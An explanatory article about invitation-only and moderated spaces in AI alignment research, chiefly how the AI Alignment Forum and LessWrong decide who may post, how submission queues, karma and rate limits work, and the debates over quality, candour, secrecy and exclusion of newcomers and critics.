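# Invitation-only forums, workshops and channels in AI alignment research: discussion quality and exclusion

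## Why did alignment researchers want restricted places to talk?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of the field's discussion happens on public websites, but part of it happens in restricted spaces, where some people need approval to read, post or attend. The best known is the AI Alignment Forum, a public website launched in 2018 where only invited members can post without review. Others are closed workshops, private channels on chat services such as Slack and Discord, and reading groups that select their participants. Defenders of these spaces think serious technical conversation needs them, while critics think they sort researchers into insiders and outsiders and exclude capable newcomers and dissenting experts.

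### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum grew out of LessWrong, a discussion site that anyone can join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in February 2009. According to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, he was frustrated with how people reasoned on an earlier mailing list and hoped to teach the habits of thought that AI safety research would need. Every post, comment and user on LessWrong has a score, called karma, which users raise or lower by voting.

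By 2015 MIRI wanted a forum with a narrower focus than LessWrong. It had been sending academics to LessWrong to read its work on decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose, and they wondered why the site also carried threads on polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. MIRI publicly launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use, according to its post *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory, according to the forum's welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015). For them the new forum was a step towards openness, since anyone could now read what they wrote. Posting was still restricted, however. A stranger could submit a link, but the public saw it only after two members had liked it, and the administrators gave posting rights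 to people who had linked to good work of their own.

LessWrong was by then in decline. Its activity had peaked between 2011 and 2013 and was lowest in 2016 and 2017. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017 and relaunched it on new code. The same team then built the Alignment Forum, which opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched on 29 October, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), the developers credited LessWrong's accessibility with bringing newcomers into the field, but wrote that researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". They also wanted to bring in people from outside MIRI's school of thought, which the older forum mostly served.

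In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Habryka presented the forum's design as an answer to a problem most sciences have. Specialists want to talk to others who share their background, while newcomers need a public discussion in which to learn and prove themselves. Under the beta announcement, one LessWrong user complained of "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the developers to at least hide it.

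The forum opened with 50 to 100 members, which was also its developers' estimate of how many people worked in the field. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that AI safety, a wider category than alignment, employed the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research. The estimates for earlier years are less reliable. McAleese's model gives roughly 50 technical researchers for 2015, but it assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now. A reader who was around at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high. Even so, a membership list that could include nearly everyone in 2018 would have had to be several times longer to do so in 2025.

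### Quality, candour and secrecy

The people who built and used these spaces gave three reasons for restricting them. They often didn't distinguish between these reasons, but each calls for a different kind of barrier.

The most familiar reason is quality. Researchers have limited time, and if weak or irrelevant posts bury the good ones, the people whose contributions matter most may stop reading. Before the launch, the Alignment Forum's developers asked people invited to the beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything). The 34 who answered gave new theoretical alignment research 4.4 on average and new machine learning work 4.2. Ordinary forecasting about advanced AI and technical ideas unrelated to alignment each got 2.2. All 34 were insiders, so the answers reflect what insiders wanted to read. Some of the unwanted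 material was off-topic, and a rule about topics can keep that out without restricting who may post.

Alignment researchers wanted restricted places to talk partly because people speak more candidly in front of some audiences than others. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, noted in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* that privately circulated drafts on AI safety often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, including comments from people who almost never wrote in public. Respondents suggested that someone who represents an organisation cannot think aloud on the record, and that sharing a draft privately lets an author choose the best critics and make embarrassing mistakes without leaving them on the internet for good. One respondent estimated that polishing a comment for public view made it take three to five times as long, which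 was often enough to put them off writing it.

The tenfold gap cannot measure the effect of privacy alone, because Google Docs also lets a reader attach a remark to a particular line and has no karma, and some of the comments only corrected typos. Dai found the closed setting more stressful than public commenting, for fear that one poor remark would mean no further invitations, and had gained access to a couple of important unpublished drafts only after hearing of them by accident. *Why I prefer public conversations* (2012) argues that a public exchange is a public good, because people who took no part in it can still learn from it. Many of the arguments in the drafts' margins never reached such readers.

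The case for secrecy rests on the fear that some ideas do harm by spreading. On 22 November 2018, less than a month after the launch of the forum it had helped to build, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. It compared alignment insights with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding error, makes calculations safer but not faster, so if alignment insights are like that, researchers should publish them widely. People can run an image classifier without thinking about probability theory, but it was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. An alignment insight of that sort might speed up the building of powerful systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Since it is very hard to predict which sort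 a new idea will be, MIRI chose to wait before publishing. It conceded that the worry matters less if such systems are already close, because its theories would then have little time to influence them.

MIRI's case was also partly about candour. Its researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and reported that they could "think more freely" at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. These reports came from people who had chosen the arrangement, and the policy kept most of the resulting work private, so outsiders could not judge whether the freer thinking was better.

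Only secrecy strictly requires preventing outsiders from reading a forum. A forum can protect the quality of discussion by controlling who writes, even if anyone can read it. Candour falls somewhere in between, because even a silent audience can inhibit people.

### Two arguments from Yudkowsky

Long before the Alignment Forum existed, Yudkowsky had written both a case for exclusion and a warning against it. He argued for exclusion in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. The post is dated 21 April 2009 on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, which puts it two months after LessWrong opened.

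Yudkowsky's essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism" describes how a community with good conversation declines. A "fool" joins and lowers the quality of discussion a little, or more if the fool is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to reply with corrections. The place becomes less enjoyable. A second fool arrives, and the two talk to each other. Some of the old members then leave, beginning with those who have the highest standards and the best alternatives, and weaker newcomers replace them. No single offender ever seems bad enough to justify censorship, so moderators who wait for an outrageous case act far too late. Yudkowsky expected academics to find censorship distasteful, and replied that universities can allow free speech because tuition fees and grades already keep most people out. He also told readers who hesitated to downvote a comment that seemed poor, for fear of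 punishing mere disagreement, to trust their judgment, because he thought that nine times out of ten the comment really was poor.

Yudkowsky's essay recommends active moderators and a willingness to downvote, not an invitation list, and LessWrong remained a site anyone could join. The essay draws on his own experience of online communities, and other people's experience differs. In *Discourse Norms*, a LessWrong discussion of moderation, one participant replied that the communities they had watched go bad did so because users downvoted opponents and moderators did favours for friends. LessWrong's history page attributes the departures during the site's own slump, around 2013, to the growth of an in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, to other projects, and to writers who wanted their own blogs. It does not mention a flood of bad posts. This account fits the essay's claim that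 people with good alternatives leave first, but does not support its claim that bad posts drive them out.

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) warns that a group's beliefs may become more extreme after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal. The first members to leave are likely to be the relatively sceptical ones, who had been holding the others back, and those who stay then argue only among themselves. The title compares this to cooling a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest escape, since these take more than their share of the energy with them. Expelling dissenters has the same effect on a group, and it repeats itself, because once the oddest member has gone somebody else becomes the oddest. Yudkowsky advised waiting until well after an expulsion seems justified before carrying it out.

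One of the essay's examples has since been challenged. It drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a flying-saucer group whose members supposedly held their beliefs more firmly after the predicted flood did not come. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped. The mechanism does not depend on that one case, but the remaining evidence for it is anecdotal: a split among Ayn Rand's followers, and a mailing list that moved left after a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit.

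Both essays are about the damage done when the wrong people leave, but they imply opposite policies for moderators. Moderators should exclude people early and on suspicion if the main danger is that good contributors drift away from bad company, but late and reluctantly if it is that sceptics drift away from believers. Yudkowsky saw the tension, and the 2007 essay also cites the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that a science makes real progress only once its members stop trying to be understood by outsiders. Yudkowsky accepts in a footnote that a technical mailing list may have to exclude even kindly people who lack the background, but thinks moderators should be slow to eject articulate troublemakers, because they make milder disagreement look respectable.

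That leaves the gatekeeper to tell an uninformed contributor from a dissenting one. The gatekeeper can err by admitting a person or text that adds nothing (a false acceptance) or by excluding one that would have added something (a false rejection). The 2009 essay is mostly about false acceptances and the 2007 essay about false rejections. Outside critics, who have relevant expertise but reject assumptions common in the alignment community or work outside its institutions, are the hardest to judge because insiders can mistake disagreement with a premise for a failure to do the reading. A reader named denis_bider commented on the 2007 essay that excluding dissenters speeds a group up, which helps if the group is right but moves it faster towards the wrong things if it is wrong.

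### Kinds of restriction

How likely each error is, and whether anyone notices it, depends on how a space restricts entry. A space may let outsiders read a discussion without letting them take part. Gatekeepers may approve a person once and trust whatever that person posts afterwards, or they may judge each text on its merits. Filtering people takes less work, but it disadvantages an unknown author with one excellent idea. Filtering before publication spares readers the weak material but also hides rejected work from anyone who might have defended it. Filtering afterwards, through votes and removals, lets people see and reverse mistakes, but it exposes readers to some weak material in the meantime.

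The table applies these distinctions to the four kinds of restricted space and, for comparison, to LessWrong. Workshops, channels and reading groups vary, so their rows describe the usual arrangement. LessWrong is partly filtered too, since moderators assess each newcomer's first post or comment and may reject it, according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*.

| Space | Open to read? | Open to write? | Filters people or texts? | Before or after publication? |
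|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | Yes | Members only, plus work by others that members or moderators let in | People first; texts in the case of non-members | Before for membership; often after for non-members' work, which can appear on LessWrong first |
| Closed workshop | No, though participants may publish results later | Participants only | People | Before |
| Private chat channel | No | Admitted users only | People | Before entry; administrators can remove people or messages later |
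| Selective reading group | Usually not, though the texts it reads may be public | Participants only | People | Before |
| LessWrong (for comparison) | Yes | Yes, once a first contribution passes | Mostly texts | Before for a first contribution; mostly after for later ones |

The Alignment Forum is the only one of the four whose discussions outsiders can normally read. Restricting it therefore can't keep those discussions secret and does little for people who are nervous of an audience, so the main argument for the restriction has to be that it improves quality. Outsiders can judge the quality for themselves by reading the posts, whereas for a workshop or a private channel they mostly have to rely on what participants tell them.

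## How does the Alignment Forum decide who posts and what appears?

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database, codebase and user accounts, though they look like separate websites. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where non-members can comment on it. The forum is in effect a selection from LessWrong, so running it means deciding which posts and comments to include and whom to trust to add them without approval.

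### Two sites, one database

When a member publishes something on the forum, the software also posts it to LessWrong. Material from LessWrong appears on the forum only if a member or site administrator promotes it, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021. Authors keep control of promoted material and can reply directly to comments on it, even if they are not members.

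LessWrong readers therefore see every comment under a post, while Alignment Forum readers see only those that members wrote or somebody promoted. When a member replies on the forum to a comment that exists only on LessWrong, the software adds that comment too. One administrator guessed that most promoted comments arrived this way.

The Alignment Forum also has its own karma score. LessWrong displays a main score, which combines votes from both sites, beside a smaller one that counts only forum votes. The forum displays only the second, so votes from LessWrong's general readers don't affect a post's score there. The developers explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that they wanted a number closer to what technical researchers think.

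Non-members can earn karma on the AI Alignment Forum, and vote with it, once one piece of their work has reached the forum. A developer explained this in October 2018 under the forum's launch FAQ. The table shows what each group can do under the 2021 rules.

| Who | Publish on the forum | Vote with forum karma | Promote other people's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong user with nothing promoted | After review | No | No |
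| Non-member with promoted work | After review, except for replies under their own promoted work | Yes | No |
| Member | Directly | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator | Directly | Yes | Yes, and decides on submissions and invitations |

### One submission, step by step

Until August 2021, a non-member could only publish on LessWrong and hope that somebody would promote the post to the Alignment Forum. A doctoral student complained publicly in spring 2021 about failing to become a member. In the discussion that followed, an administrator outlined a review queue, and the forum opened one a few months later.

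Non-members can submit work on the forum itself. In a notice on the editing page, *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, the AI Alignment Forum promises them a decision within three days. After submitting, they see a confirmation message, Ruben Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, with a reminder that they can find their pending submissions on their profile pages.

The post appears on LessWrong immediately, whatever the Alignment Forum later decides. Anyone can discuss it there, and the student can correct it. LessWrong's moderators must also approve first-time authors, and they publish rejections with reasons in the site's *Moderation Log*.

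An administrator then decides whether the post suits the forum. As a rule of thumb, a contribution fits if its author would raise it with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop. The administrators also look at the reaction on LessWrong, and will probably accept a post that several members are already discussing there. These discussions give them expert advice, but also make the outcome depend partly on whether the right members happened to be reading that week.

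If the administrator accepts the post, it appears on the forum and the student can reply to members there. If not, the student gets an explanation of at least one sentence, and the post stays public on LessWrong without the forum's audience or endorsement. Members can still promote it to the forum if they think the administrators undervalued it.

Authors who have already published on LessWrong can ask the administrators directly to consider a post. Before the queue existed, one administrator reported answering one or two such requests a month and said they could handle ten times as many. Neither the FAQ nor the notices give an acceptance rate, so it is hard to tell how selective the queue is. The process is expected to reject some submissions wrongly, and a commenter under the FAQ wrote that researchers should be able to trust that everything on the forum will interest them, "even at the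 expense of some false negatives".

Acceptance does not mean that an expert has checked the work. The FAQ likens the forum's voting to peer review, but Habryka reported in January 2023 that many people in the field wanted something closer to actual peer review. The post, *Review AI alignment posts*, asked readers to assess alignment work through LessWrong's annual review of older posts. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who has also helped to curate the forum, doubted that such reviews would engage well with details, partly because typical commenters on the two sites did not seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of machine learning papers. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), a plan for a peer-reviewed journal, describes feedback on forums of this kind as "extremely uneven and illegible", with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work.

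### Who becomes a member

By August 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments to the forum, which then had 50 to 100 members. Most contributors must therefore have been non-members, and an administrator confirmed that year that most people with posts on the forum were not members. The forum's FAQ still lists these figures. The totals average about two posts and nine comments a day since the October 2018 launch, though they may include older material because the developers imported the whole archive of MIRI's previous forum. The 34 respondents to the pre-launch survey had predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day.

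Membership of the AI Alignment Forum was still in the same range as at its launch, when the developers wrote that membership would grow "rarely and slowly". They planned to appoint people at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, who could invite members, because they thought researchers there knew the field better than website designers did. By 2021 an independent board of representatives from the major alignment organisations and some independent members oversaw major decisions about the forum.

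According to its 2021 FAQ, the Alignment Forum is likely to invite someone to become a member only once several existing members are excited about that person's contributions. Working in alignment research is not enough, "even if you are doing really great work". The FAQ's main justification is that members can promote other people's work, so a member with poor judgment can add any number of bad posts to the forum, not just ones they wrote. Administrators have compared membership to editing a journal or sitting on a conference's programme committee.

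Good researchers are not always good editors, so it makes sense to ask more of a curator than of an author. But the forum grants permission to post without review only together with permission to promote other people's work. Someone whom the administrators would trust only to post has to keep using the queue.

People usually join the Alignment Forum by first publishing alignment work on LessWrong, where members promote it and it earns forum karma. Habryka explained at the launch that the software recommends authors to the administrators as candidates when their work has been promoted often and has earned a lot of forum karma. Every step depends on the approval of members, or of people whose work members and administrators have promoted, so the system is likely to favour newcomers who do the sort of work that existing members value.

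Reputation and personal contact can lead to an invitation too. An administrator who took over invitations some time after the launch said people could get in by writing good comments on LessWrong, by having done alignment work the administrator knew and thought well of, or by coming to an event whose attendees seemed to merit membership. The same administrator went through old applications before a blog-writing day at MIRI's summer fellowship and approved three or four people.

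Those applicants used a form on the forum's website to point to their research. The administrators considered this information when they next decided to invite people, but they did not normally reply. By 2021 they had conceded that they should have made clearer how the process worked.

The administrator who had taken over invitations proposed to judge candidates for membership by whether their comments deserved regular promotion, but found it difficult to say what made a comment helpful. Someone involved in the forum's design argued that the standards had to be opaque because it is difficult to know in advance who is suitable. The design was meant to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, since anyone could post on LessWrong and good work posted there would also appear on the Alignment Forum. After reading the student's complaint, this person concluded that the arrangement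 was not working and that the forum should become more open to outside participants, but was not sure how.

### Why the developers chose this design

The developers consulted alignment researchers while setting up the forum, and almost all agreed that they would not take part in an open one. They expected any open forum to be full of poor discussion. An administrator later said that the restriction accounted for nearly all of the forum's value to these researchers, because it let them assume that anything they found there was worth reading and made them more comfortable sending links to colleagues.

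This evidence is the forum developers' report of what researchers said they would do. It is in slight tension with the developers' observation that many of the researchers they most wanted were already checking LessWrong frequently. A researcher may be happy to browse an open site without wanting to discuss professional work there. But the researchers' habits show that poor comments elsewhere on a site did not necessarily drive them away from it.

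The Alignment Forum was tied to LessWrong because people seldom check several forums regularly. According to the administrators, earlier alignment forums had usually failed because they never attracted enough users, and a separate site would probably have failed in the same way. In their survey before the launch, the developers asked whether the connection with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The mean answer was 3.7. Only one person expected to contribute less, and the median was 3, so about half or more of the respondents expected no difference.

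The developers also considered trial memberships, but decided they would take more moderation than the team could provide. Almost everyone they consulted expected people to feel disappointed or angry when a trial ended without an invitation. The student who had complained about the forum replied that a community unwilling to offer trials can look as though it does not want to grow.

Detailed feedback on every submission would have taken even more work, which an administrator estimated would occupy two or three people full-time. The same administrator had long resisted a submission queue because authors might spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without a response, and then learn that the work had been wasted. The queue that opened in August 2021 answers most of this objection, because submissions appear on LessWrong immediately. Authors are promised only one sentence of feedback, which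 also limits the work involved. The student had suggested something similar, arguing that people told to expect one sentence will not be angry when they get one.

### Few curators and long gaps

Promotion depends on members acting as curators, but administrators said in 2021 that a few users did almost all of the promoting. One member had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and did not think of curation as something that members did. Another regular user did not know that comments on LessWrong often moved to the forum.

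At one stage, only eight people could promote a LessWrong post to the forum, including Habryka, Shah, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. Other members could only suggest posts, and an administrator known as Vaniver usually handled the suggestions. One of the eight admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly", and was not sure they had ever promoted one they hadn't known about before it was published. This put authors without contacts among the eight at a disadvantage.

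Authors also could not tell why nothing had happened to their posts. One LessWrong contributor, who thought the forum had passed over some of their most relevant work, wondered whether every administrator had read the posts and turned them down or whether nobody had looked. An administrator replied that it was more likely that nobody had looked. The 2021 queue addresses this problem by requiring someone to make a decision, but it helps only authors who submit to it, and only while someone is running it.

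Vaniver, the administrator who took over invitations to the Alignment Forum, described a transition period in which nobody had been actively promoting posts and comments or adding members. In 2021 an administrator again acknowledged that nobody was responsible for adding members. In January 2023 Habryka wrote that he had "definitely been neglecting engineering and mechanism design" for the forum for quite a while, and that things were not working that well. By then readers had also pointed out that the FAQ's reading list for newcomers was badly out of date.

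When nobody is looking after the forum, members can still post, but submissions and applications from everyone else pile up. Neglect therefore mainly hurts non-members, who are also least able to find out what has gone wrong.

### From a hub for the field to one venue among several

At launch, the developers wanted the forum to be a "single online hub" where alignment researchers could discuss all the ideas in their field. Habryka described the closure of MIRI's older forum as part of an effort to centralise the discussion. The 2021 FAQ restated this goal and added that the forum should become the field's archive and library.

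Habryka later gave a different account. He wrote that the forum was meant to give the field some public place to talk, and was never intended as the central place for all alignment discussion. When it began, he said, nearly everyone in the field had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Now that the field was much bigger, he rather wished alignment researchers had another forum to go to, so that his team would be freer to shape a culture with its own background assumptions.

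The two accounts are hard to reconcile as descriptions of what the developers intended in 2018, but easier to understand as responses to a change in the field. When almost all alignment researchers shared an intellectual background, a forum for people with that background could also serve the whole field. It could no longer do both once many researchers had arrived from elsewhere, and Habryka preferred to keep the shared background. He said that he was much more interested in reading work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks by people who had read the Sequences, though he accepted that others might have learned the same skills in other ways. His preference is narrower than the standard in the FAQ, which is relevant work of high quality.

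He expected changes within months, and mentioned renaming the forum, starting a broader one, or shutting it down and leaving others to fill the gap. But in December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, still listed the AI Alignment Forum among its projects under that name. In its fundraising appeal, Lightcone said the original goal was to make the field's core ideas available online, so that people no longer had to learn them by talking to a few researchers. It considered that goal largely achieved, and quoted Shah's judgment from 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". This is a success for people who want to read about alignment, but it is little evidence about whether the right people can take part.

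The appeal also warned that Lightcone would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 raised, just above that minimum, towards a goal of $2 million.

In 2026 the forum's published rules are still those of August 2021. Members can post directly, while everyone else's submissions go into a three-day queue. The same small organisation maintains both the forum and LessWrong, where the amount of new content submitted more than tripled in 2025. Much of that content broke LessWrong's rules on AI-generated writing. The moderators have to divide their time between this growing workload and the forum's queue.

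## How open is LessWrong, the site anyone can join?

The Alignment Forum's developers argued that its small membership matters less if newcomers can reach it through LessWrong. That argument depends on how open LessWrong is. An unknown author who hopes to reach the Alignment Forum this way must first get past LessWrong's moderators, who check newcomers' first contributions and have been stricter since 2023, especially about posts on AI.

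### The influx of 2023

LessWrong's traffic doubled in the year to spring 2023, as AI became mainstream news. The site ranked well in search results, and Yudkowsky had just written about the dangers of AI in *Time* magazine. The moderators debated whether traffic would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year.

In April 2023 the LessWrong team announced heavier moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. The team thought that newcomers increasingly came to talk about AI and had no particular attachment to the site's standards of argument. One moderator reported downvoting many more new posts than before. The fall in quality is the impression of people who read the submissions, unlike the rise in traffic, which was measured.

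Almost immediately afterward, LessWrong began hiding new users' comments until a moderator approved them and requiring users to have somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote. Votes determine how prominently the site displays a post, so the voting threshold stopped a large influx of newcomers from changing what everyone else saw.

A moderator explained the stricter standard with a scale from 0 (spam) to 7 (the work of the very top researchers). Until then the team had approved almost anything at level 2, meaning reasonably well written or at least earnest, and had often downvoted it straight away. Now the moderator expected to require something between 2.5 and 4, where level 4 excludes introductory questions. Unless moderators get better at telling good posts from bad, they can accept fewer bad ones only by rejecting more good ones. When few newcomers arrive, the site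 can absorb some weak posts, so leniency makes sense. With ten times as many newcomers, this moderator would rather turn away some good posts. An author's chances therefore depend partly on how many other people are submitting at the time.

### First posts, especially about AI

Moderators told newcomers to treat a first post like a university application and to make its main point clear in about three sentences, because moderators had many submissions to read and could not spend long on each. Fiction and long manifestos were more likely to fail, partly because they are hard to judge quickly. Newcomers could try them later, once they had shown they could write something plainer.

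Posts about AI faced higher standards because there were so many of them. The discussion of the announcement includes a reading list for people writing such posts, which covers the orthogonality thesis (a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek resources and power). A moderator advised people whose posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, think about one unanswered question for about four hours, and then write up the result. The moderator was happy to lose people who seemed confused and were unwilling to do 20 hours of work. That is a lot to ask of an expert in another field who has a single objection, though not of someone who wants a career in alignment research.

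Before 2023 the moderators could either let a weak first post through for users to vote down, which wasted many people's time, or block it without anyone else knowing. The public log of rejections, which the team announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), was a compromise. Standard reasons for rejection include "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, and muddled reasoning. Anyone who thinks the moderators have made a mistake can message them, raise the case in a monthly open thread or write a post about it.

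The team argued that newcomers should feel freer to submit under this system, since a private note from a moderator hurts less than downvotes from a crowd. But failed first attempts also remain permanently visible in the log, and a moderator acknowledged that the added transparency caused more embarrassment.

A reader who looked through the early rejections found an article in Chinese, a message from someone who heard voices at night, and crackpot theories. There were also beginners' questions and mediocre stories about AI that this reader would have welcomed once a month but not every day. The reader came away with more respect for the moderators. Anyone can read the same rejections, which makes LessWrong's filter unusually easy to check. But the log doesn't include what people decided not to submit after reading the requirements.

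### Criticism that repeats old arguments

The moderators were uneasy about applying these standards to their critics. In the April announcement, they conceded that "there's something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and named groupthink as an obvious hazard. But much of the criticism they received was poorly argued or repeated points already discussed at length on the site. After the *Time* article, some people arrived to call the community a doomsday cult. A moderator thought this was a reasonable first impression but saw no value in hearing it again from each new arrival.

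A draft explanation for rejected authors gave failure to build on well-known replies as the first reason for rejection, and noted that the site's core readings ran to more than half a million words. One commenter objected to the wording, saying moderators should reject a post because others have already answered its argument, not because its author hasn't read everything. Another participant asked how authors could know their argument was new if they didn't know the standard ones.

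The two tests would often give the same result, but a moderator who looks for signs that the author knows the literature would probably reject a good new point from a critic who has read little, whereas one who judges the argument would accept it. Looking for those signs is much quicker, and the moderators were short of time.

A user who also worked in academia found the approach ironic. This user wrote that many people on LessWrong were upset at being ignored by academics, yet routinely reinvented existing concepts and proposed solutions that a journal would dismiss as infeasible. The user argued that newcomers without LessWrong's background often had other relevant knowledge and that a high bar would deter them, especially since LessWrong's canon was scattered, very long and partly out of date, which made it harder to learn than an academic literature. The user added that explaining basic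 ideas to outsiders could reveal problems with those ideas.

The reply was that it depended on numbers. A large community can explain itself to a few newcomers, but it cannot carry on a conversation if half the posts ignore what it has already worked out. This is a good answer to the complaint about deterring people, at least while the influx lasts, but not to the academic's last point, because a community that stops explaining its assumptions loses one way of finding out that they are wrong.

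### How automatic rate limits work

Newcomers who pass the first check still have less freedom than established users. Later in 2023 the site began to restrict how often people could post, based on the votes they received. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* describes the rules. The limits depend on a user's total karma and on the "recent karma" from their last 20 posts and comments, excluding their votes for themselves. The software also counts how many different people have downvoted that recent work, so that one angry reader or a small clique cannot easily silence someone. The table gives the main limits as of 25 January 2025.

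| Condition | Comments allowed | Posts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | 1 a day | 1 every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | 3 a day | No extra limit |
| Recent karma −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour | No extra limit |
| Recent karma −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day | No extra limit |
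| Recent karma −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 every three days, if total karma is 500 or lower | 1 a week |
| Recent karma −30 or lower, at least 5 downvoters, total −1 or lower | 1 a week, counting only the past month's karma | 1 every two weeks |

According to a later note in the same post, the escalating limits apply only to users with negative total karma, because the team had no measure good enough to avoid false positives. The list still includes thresholds that users with positive totals could meet, so it is unclear exactly whom each one affects.

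Newcomers face simpler and stricter rules. Someone with zero karma can write three comments a day, including replies under their own posts. If their karma falls to −1, they can write only one comment a day and one post a fortnight. A single downvote can be enough, because the rule has no minimum number of downvoters. The designer of the limits reasoned that a new user with negative karma was probably a spammer or badly confused about the site. They compared the limit to a spam filter, which sometimes catches an innocent message but does little lasting harm, and apologised in advance to people who had posted in good faith.

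The harm lasts longer for people on the stricter limits. A user who can comment once every three days needs 60 days to replace the 20 contributions that the software counts, unless other people upvote them in the meantime.

### The dispute over rate limits and bans

Many people who ran into the limits believed voters were punishing them for disagreeing with the site's consensus. The designer accepted that this sometimes happened but thought it was not usually the explanation. In their experience, readers heavily upvoted well-argued dissent. One of their two examples was a critique of MIRI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site. The other was a list by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

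Both authors were already well known to LessWrong's readers, so these cases provide little evidence of how a stranger with the same arguments would have fared. The designer also observed that weak posts usually gain some karma if they agree with the consensus and lose some if they oppose it. Since the limits depend on karma, mediocre newcomers will tend to gain full posting rights if they agree with the community and lose them if they disagree, which gives dissenters fewer chances to improve.

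One user who hit a limit responded with ironic advice on avoiding it. The user suggested never replying to a foolish comment, because its author may retaliate with a strong downvote, which counts for several ordinary ones. The user also advised anyone already under a limit to write bland comments that nobody will vote on, to push the unpopular ones out of the last 20. The designer looked through this user's history and concluded that the system probably shouldn't have limited them. The safeguard against lone downvoters could fail for frequent commenters, who collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their work. One strong downvote can then push them over the threshold. The designer also saw no easy way for voters to tell a correct technical point from a crank's imitation of one.

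Before the limits existed, a commenter proposed that the developers apply the rules to the early comments of people who later became clearly good contributors, and drop the idea if it would have blocked more than a handful of those comments. The designer compared the measures with current users and with moderators' intuitions about them. That is a weaker test because it leaves out people who might have become good contributors but gave up.

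Moderators can also impose limits by hand, and in April 2024 a user who had received one published a list of more than a dozen others who had too. Several people on the list were very worried about the dangers of AI, though the user had expected to find that the moderators were targeting people who doubted them. The user complained instead that the moderators had neither warned these people nor pointed to a rule they had broken, even though most of them seemed to be contributing in earnest.

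A moderator said the site was trying out a rule that flagged users after about five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma, on comments whose overall score was already negative. Moderators reviewed each case and limited the user in 60% of them. The moderator did not think the rule had "an amazing track record so far". Users limited this way saw no explanation when they tried to comment.

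Habryka defended the decisions. He wrote that what mattered was whether someone improved the discussion, not how hard they tried. He had spent many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback and found that it rarely helped, except with young people and those still learning English. He thought the moderators owed established users an explanation and a chance to argue, and admitted they had not done enough of this, but he thought they owed new users relatively little. He described LessWrong as a walled garden and wrote, "You do not by default have the right to be here". He said he tried to judge people's reasoning rather than their conclusions, and held himself to a higher standard before restricting anyone who disagreed with him. He asked readers to complain if he failed.

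His policy has moderators spend their time on the users who have invested most in the site. It also makes moderators least likely to discover their mistakes about newcomers. Established users who receive a limit can protest and have friends who will notice, but a newcomer can leave after one attempt without anyone knowing what they would have written next.

In August 2025, Habryka banned Said Achmiz, a prolific critic of other people's posts and a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, for three years. He explained why in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, which took him dozens of hours to write. Habryka had already spent about a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. His main argument was that a persistent critic who only asks questions can wear down any author, however good the author's work, because he estimated that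 answering a critical comment to readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing one. Habryka acknowledged that many users credited Achmiz with keeping the site honest. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) makes that case, praising him as someone who, like Socrates, knows what he does not know.

Habryka also observes in the post that, a few replies deep in a thread with Achmiz, nearly all the votes came from the moderators and a very small group of highly active users. Votes from such threads count towards recent karma like any others, so a rate limit may reflect the opinion of far fewer people than its designer intended.

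### Text written with language models

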